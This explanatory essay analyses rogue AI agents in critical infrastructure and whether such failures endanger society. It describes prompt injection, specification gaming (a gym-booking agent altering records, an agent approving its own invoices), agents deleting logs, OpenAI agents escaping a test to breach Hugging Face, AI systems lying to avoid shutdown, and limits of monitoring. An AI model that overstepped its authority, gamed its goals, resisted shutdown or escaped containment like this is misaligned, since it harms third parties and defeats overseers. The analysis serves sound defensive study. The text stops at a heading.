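# Rogue AI agents in banks, power grids and military networks, and when a cyber incident becomes a problem for society

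## AI agents, security breaches and critical systems

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools and accounts to take a series of actions without a person approving each one. Banks use agents to look for fraud, and cyber security agencies report that agents are also used across critical infrastructure and defence. Agents can fail like any other software, but because they choose their own steps, they can also fail in ways their designers did not anticipate. Usually the organisation running the agent bears the damage and its staff fix it. But whole populations depend on the services of some organisations, and writers disagree about whether a misbehaving agent inside such an organisation is still an IT fault or already a danger to people who have never dealt with it.

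### What an agent is

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, which has learned from huge quantities of text and produces text in response to instructions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a paper by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes the other components as tools the model can call, outside data it can read, a memory and a planning routine. A designer sets the agent's goal (the paper's example is "minimise downtime for this server"), the conditions that trigger it, and its privileges, meaning what it may read, change or send. The agent then works out the steps. Some agents can also create other agents and delegate parts of the job to them.

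Offices have run unattended software for decades, but AI agents are harder to predict. A scheduled script executes the lines its programmer wrote. Trading bots and ad-buying platforms also have feedback loops and a memory of past transactions, but *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) points out that they still work towards a fixed objective with a bounded set of actions. An observer can mostly list in advance what such a system might do and how it might fail. Nobody can do this for an agent that chooses its tools and intermediate steps as it runs. Some products sold as "agents" lack that freedom, so the name is poor evidence of how much autonomy a product has. The paper cites a distinction that the AI company Anthropic draws between workflows, in which the model and its tools follow paths fixed in code, and agents, in which the model directs its own process.

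An agent needs credentials to act, the keys or tokens with which one program proves its identity to another. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* distinguishes between capability (what the system can do), access (what its credentials open) and intended authority (what the operator meant it to do). Access often exceeds authority because broad permissions are easier to set up. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when its job concerns only the person who asked.

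### Four routes to a dangerous agent

The simplest way an AI agent can cause harm is by making a mistake. Language models produce plausible but false statements, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute partly to training. Training rewards output that resembles what people rate highly and does little to teach a model the limits of its knowledge. A chatbot only displays a false statement, but an agent may act on it before anyone has read it.

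An agent can also exceed its authority in pursuing its goal. In one form of this, which engineers call specification gaming, the agent meets the literal terms of its goal by a shortcut that defeats the purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report of a case that reached the news in August 2026, in which an AI assistant asked to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve places beyond the permitted period. The assistant reportedly also removed another customer from a waiting list and then could not reverse the change. The user had approved none of this. Only a gym class was at stake, but the agent caused a loss to somebody who had given it no instructions, and that kind of loss is what matters in larger systems.

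In the third route, an outsider manipulates the agent. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a hostile instruction inside an email or a web page can redirect it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It often produces a "confused deputy", a trusted program with high privileges that acts for someone who has none.

Finally, attackers can use their own agents. In separate advice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that malicious actors already embed AI models in their operations to automate the early stages of an attack. The victim has given such an agent no authority, and the agent may follow its owner's instructions exactly.

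A *rogue agent* is an agent that acts outside its authority, whether because of error, a badly specified goal, a goal nobody set, or manipulation. The six agencies use the phrase more narrowly, for a compromised agent that spreads trouble to other agents. The wider sense is more useful to an operator, who rarely knows the cause at the start of an incident. It excludes an attacker's own agent that follows the attacker's instructions, which is an intruder. In practice, the two are harder to tell apart once the intruder holds stolen credentials, because its actions then appear under the name of the firm's own agent.

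### One payment, step by step

The agencies describe a firm that uses an AI agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, the firm gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. When an invoice arrives, the agent might read it, find the matching contract, compare the amount and bank details, approve the invoice, post the payment and write a log entry. Other agents, such as one that forecasts the firm's cash, then accept the result without checking it.

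Errors start when the agent reads a document. It may misread 10,500 as 105,000, or fail to find a contract and invent a plausible clause. If it can post payments of any size, the error leads to a wrong payment, and the forecasting agent then plans around a false figure.

The second route starts at the approval step. Suppose the firm measures its agent by the share of invoices paid on time, and one invoice is waiting for a manager's signature. If the agent has write access to the approval records, it could enter the approval itself, with valid credentials and no outsider involved.

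The agencies' own scenario is the clearest example of manipulation. A malicious actor takes over a minor tool connected to the agent's workflow and in effect inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Discovery is delayed because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work. An attacker's own agent would instead use a stolen key to pose as the payment agent. Monitoring tools trained on normal activity may miss this too, because the activity appears to come from a trusted agent.

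An agent that unlocks staff accounts takes fewer steps, but they are arguably more dangerous. It might confuse two people with similar names, skip an identity check to close tickets faster, or accept a persuasive message from a stranger. Each of these unlocks an account that may have far greater privileges than the agent itself.

For nearly every way an agent can cause a loss, the same few controls determine how large the loss is: a cap on payments, a second approval stored where the agent cannot write, and a new authority check for each action. These controls don't depend on knowing why the agent misbehaved.

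### What a breach damages

Security specialists classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* reproduces the definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under these, confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, so that the wrong people cannot read the data. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, so that the data are correct. Availability means timely and reliable access, so that the service works when someone needs it.

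| | Bank | Power grid | Military network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality lost | An outsider reads customers' account histories | An outsider obtains the diagrams of a substation | An adversary learns where units are |
| Integrity lost | A balance includes money the customer does not have | A control-room screen shows a live line as dead | A report places a friendly unit in the wrong valley |
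| Availability lost | Card payments fail for an afternoon | Operators cannot reach their breakers remotely | A warning arrives too late to use |

Staff tend to notice a loss of availability within minutes, but a loss of integrity can look like normal operation. It is also harder to repair, because restarting a system does not correct wrong records. The Dubai Financial Services Authority paper therefore treats restored service as insufficient and sets the goal of "trusted recovery", in which the operator can again rely on its identities, data and transaction records.

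A *breach* is unauthorised access to one organisation's systems or data, with harm mainly limited to that organisation and its customers. Breaches and rogue agents overlap only partly. The agent that entered a manager's approval had legitimate access and only the act was unauthorised, so it caused no breach in the usual sense. Most data breaches have needed no AI agent.

### Office IT and operational technology

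Power companies use *operational technology* to control breakers, valves and turbines. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes it as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. These systems have different performance, reliability and safety requirements from the computers that handle email and invoices. For example, a controller that protects a transformer often cannot respond two seconds late or restart overnight, as an office server can.

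Engineers commonly describe the arrangement as a stack called the Purdue Model. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine agencies led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), places AI on this stack. Predictive models, which might flag a generator likely to fail, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models and the agents built on them typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data exported from lower levels.

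AI agents at utilities usually do not control breakers directly, and the nine agencies want to keep it that way. They advise operators to send data out of the control network, so that AI systems need no standing connection into it, and to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop. They also say that any process that relies on AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation, and that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. This separation is a design choice, however, and it is under some pressure because equipment vendors increasingly build AI into the devices themselves, and some of those devices need an internet connection to work.

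A bank has much less of this buffer because its product is a set of records. A utility could lose its business systems for a day and still supply power, but a bank provides its service through those systems. Armed forces run both kinds of system, office networks as well as sensors and weapons.

### How far agents are in use

Finance has the best data on the adoption of AI agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 203 fintechs (technology-led financial firms) and 149 traditional institutions between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still running pilots and 23% at the more mature stages, which the Centre calls scaling and transforming. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). The overall figure may well overstate adoption across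 the industry, because firms volunteered and rated themselves, and smaller institutions made up a relatively high share of the sample. The data are also about nine months old, and the field changes quickly.

More importantly, an institution can adopt AI without letting an agent move money. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office functions. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large international bank that runs an agent continuously across its fraud monitoring. The monitoring takes in more than 80 million signals a day, and the agent judges how serious a suspicious pattern is and drafts a rule to catch it. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped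 cut fraud losses by over 20% in half a year, but the bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. Although fully deployed, it has almost no authority to act, and less than a small pilot that holds a payment key would have. The Board also finds little evidence that generative AI trades fully autonomously, although institutions are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution.

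Official statements about power grids and armed forces are vaguer. CISA's guidance describes where AI is typically found in a plant but does not count agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write in joint guidance that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", and CISA (2026), announcing the joint guidance on 1 May, refers to "mission-critical environments". Neither statement gives a number or separates trials from working systems. The same agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Probably some operators are already going beyond that advice, and some of the "mission-critical" use is routine work inside critical organisations.

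### From one organisation to many

The Cambridge survey is also relevant to a risk that no single firm can see in its own systems. Among the financial firms, 63% ran internal workflows on models from outside suppliers. 76% of firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, and the three largest cloud providers served more than 80%. This concentration could lead to a *common-mode failure*, in which many organisations fail at the same time because they rely on the same model, software or supplier. The fault doesn't have to spread from bank to bank. If a faulty model update led payment agents at forty banks to misread the same kind of invoice, all forty would go wrong independently, and so would a backup agent on the same model.

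The percentages don't show how likely that is. Many firms use several suppliers, and two customers of one supplier may run different versions. A failure in a shared model that drafts meeting notes also wouldn't disrupt payments. But firms may share more than they know. The Dubai Financial Services Authority paper warns that a varied list of direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services further down the supply chain.

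Payments, electricity and military warning are *critical functions*, services whose loss harms people who have no dealings with the operator that failed. A breach at an organisation that provides one need not interrupt it. Thieves can copy a utility's entire customer list without affecting the power supply, and the agent that paid 105,000 instead of 10,500 hurt one firm's accounts. Whether such an event grows into something larger may depend on shared suppliers, the agent's own persistence, the time available to reverse its actions, or the public's reaction. Financial authorities look for a threshold past which the system can no longer absorb the shock. The dispute is over which of these conditions must accompany a breach before it harms people outside the operator's dealings, and whether an AI agent makes those conditions more likely.

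## The view that a rogue agent in critical systems endangers society

Some writers think a rogue agent endangers society as soon as it is inside an important enough organisation. The main statement of this view is *AI Agents Are Eroding the Foundations of Cybersecurity* (Mastrogiacomo, 2025), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers. Mastrogiacomo asks readers to imagine a rogue agent in their bank, their state's power grid or their nation's military networks, and writes that the problem then "stops being a traditional cybersecurity issue" and starts to look like a threat to everyone.

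According to his AI Frontiers author page, Rosario Mastrogiacomo is chief strategy officer at SPHERE, has a background in identity security (controlling which people and programs may enter a system), and previously held leadership roles at firms including Barclays and Lehman Brothers. So he probably knows how banks manage access. He also has a stake in the argument, because the essay recommends his forthcoming book on governing AI identities and proposes remedies from his own field. This doesn't show he is wrong, but it is a good reason to check whether the problem is as large as he describes.

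### The argument

In Mastrogiacomo's field, an identity is the information by which a system recognises a person or program, such as a password, a certificate or a temporary token. Security teams have long dealt with human identities and with machine identities, which belong to scripts that repeat one task, such as a nightly backup. He adds AI identities as a third category. Agents are machines, but he thinks they behave more like people, because they can open accounts, keep credentials and change tactics with nobody directing them. He doesn't set out his argument as a series of premises, but it comes to roughly this:

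1. Digital trust depends on actors who are predictable, auditable and accountable.
2. Security systems assume that identities are stable (after a password change, the same person is still behind the account), that access is intentional (somebody asks, and a system approves or refuses), and that behaviour follows patterns (people and programs do about the same things at about the same times).
3. AI agents break all three assumptions. They can alter how they operate, gain access outside any approved workflow, and work around the clock without forming a pattern that monitoring tools recognise.
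4. Finance, government and defence rest on these assumptions.
5. So a rogue agent there damages trust itself, and the harm reaches beyond the organisation.

The essay supports the fourth premise unevenly. It discusses payments and mentions government systems, but power grids and military networks appear only in the sentence about imagining a rogue agent inside them.

Mastrogiacomo describes one threat from outside and one from within. Outside attackers have always forged identities, but a person had to direct each attempt and left traces, such as reused credentials or bursts of activity that matched their working hours. An attacker's agent can keep adjusting its behaviour and produce a new identity whenever a system challenges the old one. His example is a card payment, in which the bank and the payment processor verify the customer unnoticed. An agent that could convincingly pose as both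 sides of the transaction would make those checks useless.

The internal threat comes from the company's own agents. Without supervision, an agent may gradually create accounts, copy permissions and collect access tokens until it can get into systems nobody meant it to use. He also argues that errors grow as they pass between agents, because one agent's wrong output becomes another's input, which he compares to microphone feedback. The two threats are connected, since a firm that governs its own agents badly is more exposed to other people's agents.

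His gravest warnings, about the "invisible trust fabric" of modern life, mostly concern agents that malicious people deploy, which are usually intruders rather than rogues. He says less about the danger from the company's own agents, citing only the build-up of access, the feedback effect and, briefly, AI systems that lied to prevent their own shutdown. The microphone comparison also omits that feedback builds only if each pass adds more than the system loses. A forecasting agent that accepts a wrong payment figure passes the error on without making it bigger.

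### Which premises are really about agents

The first premise is too strong. Fraudsters are neither predictable nor accountable, and card networks have survived them for decades by catching some and absorbing the losses from the rest. A more plausible premise is that most users must be predictable and that staff must have time to deal with the others. On that premise, whether agents break the system depends on how many misbehave and how quickly, not merely on their being present.

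The second premise describes a lot of monitoring software fairly well, and agents differ from older programs most in how patterned their behaviour is. Nightly backups already run outside working hours, but an agent can do the same task differently from one night to the next. A script uses the permissions an administrator gave it, whereas an agent may look for more. The difference in stability is less clear. A supplier can replace the model behind an agent, changing its behaviour, while the agent keeps its account and password. Ordinary software updates also change behaviour, though the vendor can usually list what changed.

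*SoK* is a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In it, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) try to sort risks to critical infrastructure into those inherited from earlier technology, those that advanced AI intensifies, and those that are qualitatively new. Failures that cascade between interdependent systems are an inherited risk, although AI adds new links. Operators trusted automated advice too much before language models existed, and persuasive models make this worse. Dependence on a shared supplier is also an old risk, but a widely used model increases the exposure.

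The review classes the gap between machine speed and human oversight as qualitatively new. Speed alone can't justify that, because stock markets had flash crashes, in which trading programs moved prices faster than people could react, long before anyone built an agent on a language model. The combination of speed and freedom to choose the next step is a better candidate, and the review mentions both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might reach civilisational scale, points out that cyber incidents, military errors and infrastructure failures all happen without advanced AI. We can therefore learn little about agents from a list of disasters in critical systems, and need to know how much agents change the frequency or size of those disasters.

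Autonomous agents complicate accountability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal paper from Queen Mary University of London with funding from Microsoft, distinguishes goal autonomy (choosing the goal), which stays with the user, from solution autonomy (choosing how to reach it), which the user hands to the agent. Regulators have assumed that whoever controls an activity can foresee its risks. Solution autonomy weakens that assumption. The supply chain weakens it further, because the developer who knows the model's flaws doesn't know how a bank will use it, and the bank may not know those flaws. A model can explain its decision, but the explanation may be unrelated to what produced the decision.

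However, the same paper reports that regulators have refused to let organisations blame the machine. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument, so somebody still had to answer for the harm. There may be nobody who could have foreseen it, though, and that problem arose here with a scoring system rather than an agent.

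### How the harm would leave the bank

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion doesn't follow, partly because the meaning of "trust" changes. In the premises, trust mostly means that one system accepts another's credentials, while in the conclusion it means people's willingness to rely on banks and governments. A thief with a copied card exploits the first kind of trust but rarely weakens the second, because the bank refunds the customer and everyone else goes on paying by card. For a rogue agent inside one bank to endanger society, the harm has to spread to people who bank elsewhere. A loss of public confidence might spread it, but Mastrogiacomo assumes that loss without explaining how it would happen.

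*Weaponized at Birth*, a 2026 post by a user of the European Commission's Futurium forum, comes slightly closer to supporting the view. It says that a failure in a bank could threaten liquidity, settlement or market confidence, that one in an energy system could affect grid dependencies, and that one in a state cyber operation could cause escalation before commanders understood what had happened. The post identifies where damage might appear but doesn't explain how it would occur. Its author is also promoting a protective product called ATLAS and calls catastrophe "guaranteed" without giving any estimates. The post shows that the view is in circulation but adds little evidence for it.

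Gideon Lichfield's Bloomberg article *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) gives a more detailed mechanism through a fictional disaster set in July 2028. Security writer Bruce Schneier carries the article on his website, Schneier on Security, where *News in the Category "Rewiring Democracy"* credits it to Lichfield.

The story starts with a minor bug at a provider that manages internet traffic. Agents at many internet companies respond by starting up servers at other cloud firms. Agents at those firms mistake the rush for an attack, lock out new customers and slow service for existing ones. Companies then switch to on-site servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Cloud-connected driverless cars stop in the road and block ambulances. Meanwhile, millions of small investors' agents trade on the unusual price movements,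 until the authorities have to shut every market.

Lichfield concedes that experts could quibble with the details, and some links do look weak. When computing work moves from a cloud firm's servers to a customer's own, much of the electricity demand moves with it, so the blackouts need more explanation. More importantly, no agent in the story goes rogue. In his words, each is "doing exactly what it's meant to". He cites a Cooperative AI Foundation report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which divides failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and his cascade is mostly miscoordination. The story supports the idea that agents could endanger society but weakens the idea that a rogue agent would be the cause. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgments of 272 specialists, describes such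 risks as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. That is only one person's comment, but it fits the story, in which a bug causes the outage and the agents turn it into a catastrophe.

In their review, Thapa and colleagues describe a less dramatic scenario for the power grid. A transmission operator uses an AI assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and vendor advice. Somebody tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks routine. A tired employee accepts it. The changed settings put neighbouring systems under stress, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and delay the repair. The scenario shows how harm could spread beyond the organisation, but it is hypothetical, and a person takes the decisive action. Thapa and colleagues also say that evidence on this kind of spread "remains sparse".

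The most developed mechanism is common-mode failure through a shared model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that financial stability depends on most trouble being local, so that when one institution errs the others absorb the shock, and that a shared model removes this protection. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper gives only their own views.

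Their analysis of monitoring shows why adding more copies of a monitor has limited benefit. Suppose N programs watch an agent, each with an error variance of σ², and a fraction *r* of that variance comes from a blind spot they all share. Averaging their reports leaves a variance of σ²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/N), which falls toward *r*σ² as N grows but never below it. If *r* is 0.25, ten monitors reduce the variance to 32.5% of a single monitor's, and a million monitors reduce it only to about 25%. Similarly, Nagaraj and Lee prove that when a group of agents runs on one model, adding more agents can't reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level.

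They also model harm that spreads from agent to agent. An outbreak can grow only if the agents' connections exceed a certain threshold, and otherwise it dies away, a condition missing from Mastrogiacomo's microphone example. Using different AI models isn't a complete defence, because agents that defer to one another more under stress can still fail together.

This provides a mechanism for Mastrogiacomo's claim but also changes it. The danger depends on how many firms share the fault, and a bank's importance matters less than he suggests. A fault in a model that only one bank uses remains that bank's problem unless it spreads through some other channel. The likelihood of a shared fault is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and describe calibration to real deployments as an unsolved problem.

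### Protection that no company is paid to provide

Most published advice on agent risk tells organisations how to protect themselves. Lichfield also thinks this is because organisations will pay for that protection, and the consultancies and cloud companies that write much of the advice are competing to sell it to them. No customer pays these companies to prevent failures from cascading across the whole economy, so he assigns that job to governments.

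Economists would call this a public good problem. People benefit from a stable system whether or not they helped pay for it, so each firm has a reason to leave the cost to others. Suppose a safeguard would cost a payment processor $10 million, and would save the processor $6 million in expected losses and everyone else $30 million. The processor would rationally refuse to buy it, although society as a whole would gain $26 million from the purchase. Nagaraj and Lee derive a general version, in which firms connected by contagion spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far a firm's failure would spread.

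The real shortfall may be smaller, because a processor that caused a crisis would also face lawsuits, lost customers and angry supervisors. Governments have also acted since November 2025, when Lichfield complained of little or no serious policy discussion. Reed and colleagues report that a UK parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for finance by the end of 2026. They also expect the UK to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by then, which would bring them partly under financial regulation. But they note that existing tools for protecting the financial system were designed for human failure and don't address failures that emerge between agents.

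The argument fits military networks least well. A defence ministry already works for the public at public expense, so if it neglects this risk, this is probably not because the benefits of reducing it go to others.

### Company remedies for a public danger

Mastrogiacomo's main remedies are a named human owner for every agent, least privilege (each agent gets only the access its job requires), and automatic circuit breakers that pause an agent when it misbehaves. Companies would carry out all three, and the essay includes no measures for governments. A sceptic could reply that if good company security solves the problem, it is an ordinary cybersecurity issue.

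I don't think that follows, because who can fix a danger and who suffers from it are separate questions.

Mastrogiacomo tells readers who worry about rogue agents to care about how businesses protect their own infrastructure. He seems to mean that this infrastructure is like a dam, which its owner maintains but which would drown the people downstream if it failed. On that reading, he exaggerates when he says the problem stops being a traditional cybersecurity issue, because the work is much the same even though more people depend on it.

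Whether the three company measures are enough is harder to say. Naming an owner makes it clear who must act, but doesn't by itself stop a harmful action. A circuit breaker helps if the damage takes time. Nagaraj and Lee consider harmful actions that are complete and irreversible the moment they begin. They calculate that, however good the monitoring is, the chance of at least one such action in a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), where Λ is their average rate. At one per century, that is about 9.5% over a decade. The result follows almost directly from their assumption that monitoring can't change Λ, so its importance depends on how many real actions are like this. Operators can also slow some actions, for instance by delaying settlement, which gives a circuit breaker time to work.

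Least privilege covers more cases, because an agent can't make a payment that its permissions rule out. Forty banks could still rely on the same model, but least privilege can limit what a shared fault lets each bank's agent do. Firms are likely to neglect it because broad permissions are convenient, and other people bear part of the loss when an agent misuses those permissions. This incentive is probably a better argument for public concern than the one Mastrogiacomo gives, and it applies most to operators whose failure would spread to others.

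## The view that it remains a security problem for the operator

Government cyber agencies take a calmer view than Mastrogiacomo. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and tell organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. On this view, a rogue agent in a bank or a utility is a fault in a system the operator chose, connected and gave permissions to, so the operator should fix it.

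Four arguments support this view: incidents come through weaknesses that security staff already know about, the controls already exist, critical operators have other ways of working when a system fails, and treating every incident as a danger to society makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. These arguments come from different people, and the agencies don't fully accept the view, since they also warn of failures that cascade from one agent to the next.

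### Old weaknesses

The best recent evidence for this view is the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. Weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), agents had exploited a flaw in the infrastructure behind OpenAI's own security testing. Exposed credentials and poorly secured test environments were common security problems long before AI agents existed.

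Several practitioners therefore saw the incident as a failure of ordinary security practice. Bernstein, a commentator quoted by eSecurity Planet, called the rogue AI narrative "definitely overblown". Alex Zenla, chief technology officer of the cloud security firm Edera, treats anything AI touches as untrusted and sees no problem with that as long as people build their systems accordingly. Zenla thought OpenAI had been reckless. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that the whole software industry needs to improve its security. The security vendor Outpost24's *OpenAI Hugging Face Breach* reports that Hugging Face itself considered the individual weaknesses well understood.

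An agent can't use a key that nobody has left in public, but removing one weakness might only have delayed these agents. Outpost24 also describes an agent that went back to earlier discoveries and changed its approach when an attempt failed. Suppose an organisation has 100 possible entry points, each with a 5% chance of being open. A human intruder with time to try ten of them gets in with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An agent that tries all 100 gets in 99.4% of the time. Real weaknesses aren't independent, because an organisation that is careless about one is probably careless about others. Trying more entry points still raises the chance of getting in, so an organisation with the same number of holes as last year could be much less safe.

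Bernstein seems to accept this. The intruder went from one compromised machine to administrative control of several clusters in under 13 hours, a speed he called a "massive shift in offensive capabilities". Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* draws a different lesson, that powerful AI systems are hard to contain. Both can be true. If agents find old weaknesses faster, operators have to do the same security work faster and plan for the times when they are too slow.

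### How much of the official advice is new

The agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the first on AI agents from the "Five Eyes" allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it runs any agent, including strong authentication, encryption, checks on suppliers and an incident plan that staff have tested. Nearly everything on the list would also suit ordinary software.

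The agencies acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that rules made for human staff don't always apply to agents. They think current testing methods can miss so much that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". Until that improves, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the way components interact, including when no single component is at fault. An operator can do this for its own systems but would struggle to do it for interactions with agents at other firms.

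The Financial Stability Board takes a similar view of finance. In its June 2026 draft, the Board offered 12 practices as a non-binding "menu", told firms to adapt existing rules on cyber risk and outside suppliers, and asked more of large, highly connected institutions than of small ones. The law firm Skadden's briefing *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises firms to compare their current governance with the practices and keep a central inventory of their AI. Skadden also expects the practices to influence supervisors, so their effect may be greater than "non-binding" suggests.

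The Board published its final version on 15 October, with stronger advice on agents. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes the main changes. The Board now calls more intensive human oversight "critical" for higher-risk uses, and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

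The Board also withdrew its June suggestion that firms with many agents adapt their human resources controls to treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. These warnings matter for the claim that the controls already exist, because many of a bank's controls on staff rely on people recognising an absurd instruction or fearing dismissal, and an operator can't count on either with an agent. A payment limit enforced by the payment system doesn't rely on them, so it should carry over to agents much better.

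### Controls on one payment agent

A payment company might let an agent release payments for business customers. The Five Eyes guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks, so read strictly, it rules this agent out. But together the two documents describe most of what a careful operator would do if it built one anyway.

The company first registers the agent with its own identity and keys, and its systems reject any agent or key that isn't in the register. Staff regularly compare the register with what is running. These checks catch forgotten pilot projects and unapproved sub-agents that try to connect under their own names. They don't catch a registered agent that misbehaves or an intruder using that agent's key. They can also miss "shadow AI", the tools that employees adopt without permission, if these work through the employees' own accounts.

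Each entry in the register also needs a named owner who has to respond when an alarm sounds. The Financial Stability Board draft recommends giving the monitoring to staff who didn't design or build the system, because they are likely to be more objective. Ownership is less clear when several agents produce one payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly cause an error, and fragmented logs hide which of them was at fault. If each agent has a different owner, there could be nobody answerable for the payment itself, so the company should probably also name an owner for the whole process.

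The company then gives the agent narrow permissions, perhaps to release one type of payment from one set of accounts, using credentials that expire when the job ends. The agencies illustrate the risk of broad permissions with a scenario about an agent that installs software patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Narrow permissions would have blocked the deletion, and a stolen credential stops working once it expires. But a credential that lasts ten minutes may still be long enough to release hundreds of payments, and an agent allowed to release one type of payment can still release a wrong payment of that type.

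Requiring human approval above a set value is meant to catch expensive mistakes. But if the limit is $10,000, an agent can release 200 payments of $9,900, a total of $1.98 million, without approval, so the company also needs a limit on the running total. The agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. Keeping reviewers attentive is the bigger difficulty. If the agent sends one reviewer 400 requests a day and each takes a minute, the reviewer spends six hours and forty minutes on approvals and will probably start approving by habit. The Board's draft tells firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything and to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions.

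For an agent with authority to switch electrical equipment, the agencies' advice to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility works better than basing approval on monetary value. Opening a breaker costs almost nothing but could cut off a hospital. The agent might read any meter without approval but need it for any action that disconnects customers.

Separate networks limit how far a fault can spread. In another of the agencies' scenarios, somebody compromises a scheduling tool used by a customer support agent, and the compromise spreads to the billing and refund agents because nothing separates them. Separation would have contained it, but the payment agent must be connected to the payment system, and cutting that connection would end the service. The barrier is also software with its own flaws, as OpenAI found with its testing infrastructure.

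The company also needs a way to stop the agent, and any sub-agents, that they can't block, such as cancelling their keys at the payment system. In advice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks for mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents where necessary. The Board's draft describes a range of these, from complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people. A person or monitoring program has to notice the problem before any of them can be used, and none of them can recall a payment that has already been sent.

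Finally, the agent should have no write access to the logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. The agent then can't erase the record of what it did, and staff can work out which payments to reverse. But logs prevent nothing on their own. The agencies describe them as massive and often redundant, and the agent's tools may act outside the part of the system that staff monitor.

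So the permissions and the limit on the running total provide most of the protection, because the payment system enforces them whether or not anyone is watching. Controls that depend on people noticing a problem are weakest against a fast agent. An operator that wants the agent to act quickly will be tempted to loosen the limits that work best.

### Working without the agent

Even if the controls fail, the service may continue. A grid company can often operate equipment by hand, and a payment company can go back to having staff release payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for systems that keep partly working when some functions fail, and for a way to restore an earlier version of an agent if that version behaved well.

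Financial firms also use scenario tests, described in the Financial Stability Board draft, to check whether their critical operations would stay within an agreed tolerance for disruption. In the UK, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of public and private bodies, keeps a library of severe but plausible scenarios for these tests. In one scenario from the 2026 edition, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and carry out theft and fraud at scale. This fits the operator view, because the library treats an agent attack as one more thing for firms to prepare for.

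A fallback only helps, though, if it can handle enough of the work. The Board reports that a large insurer uses AI to draft preliminary assessments for about 4,000 requests a month. A draft now takes about 45 seconds, where staff used to need a day for simple cases and two or three days for complex ones. If the system failed, the insurer could presumably return to the old process, provided it had kept enough people who know how to do it. Slow insurance quotes harm few people, but a payment company with too few such staff would build up a long queue of payments even if it had a fallback plan.

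### Who answers for an incident

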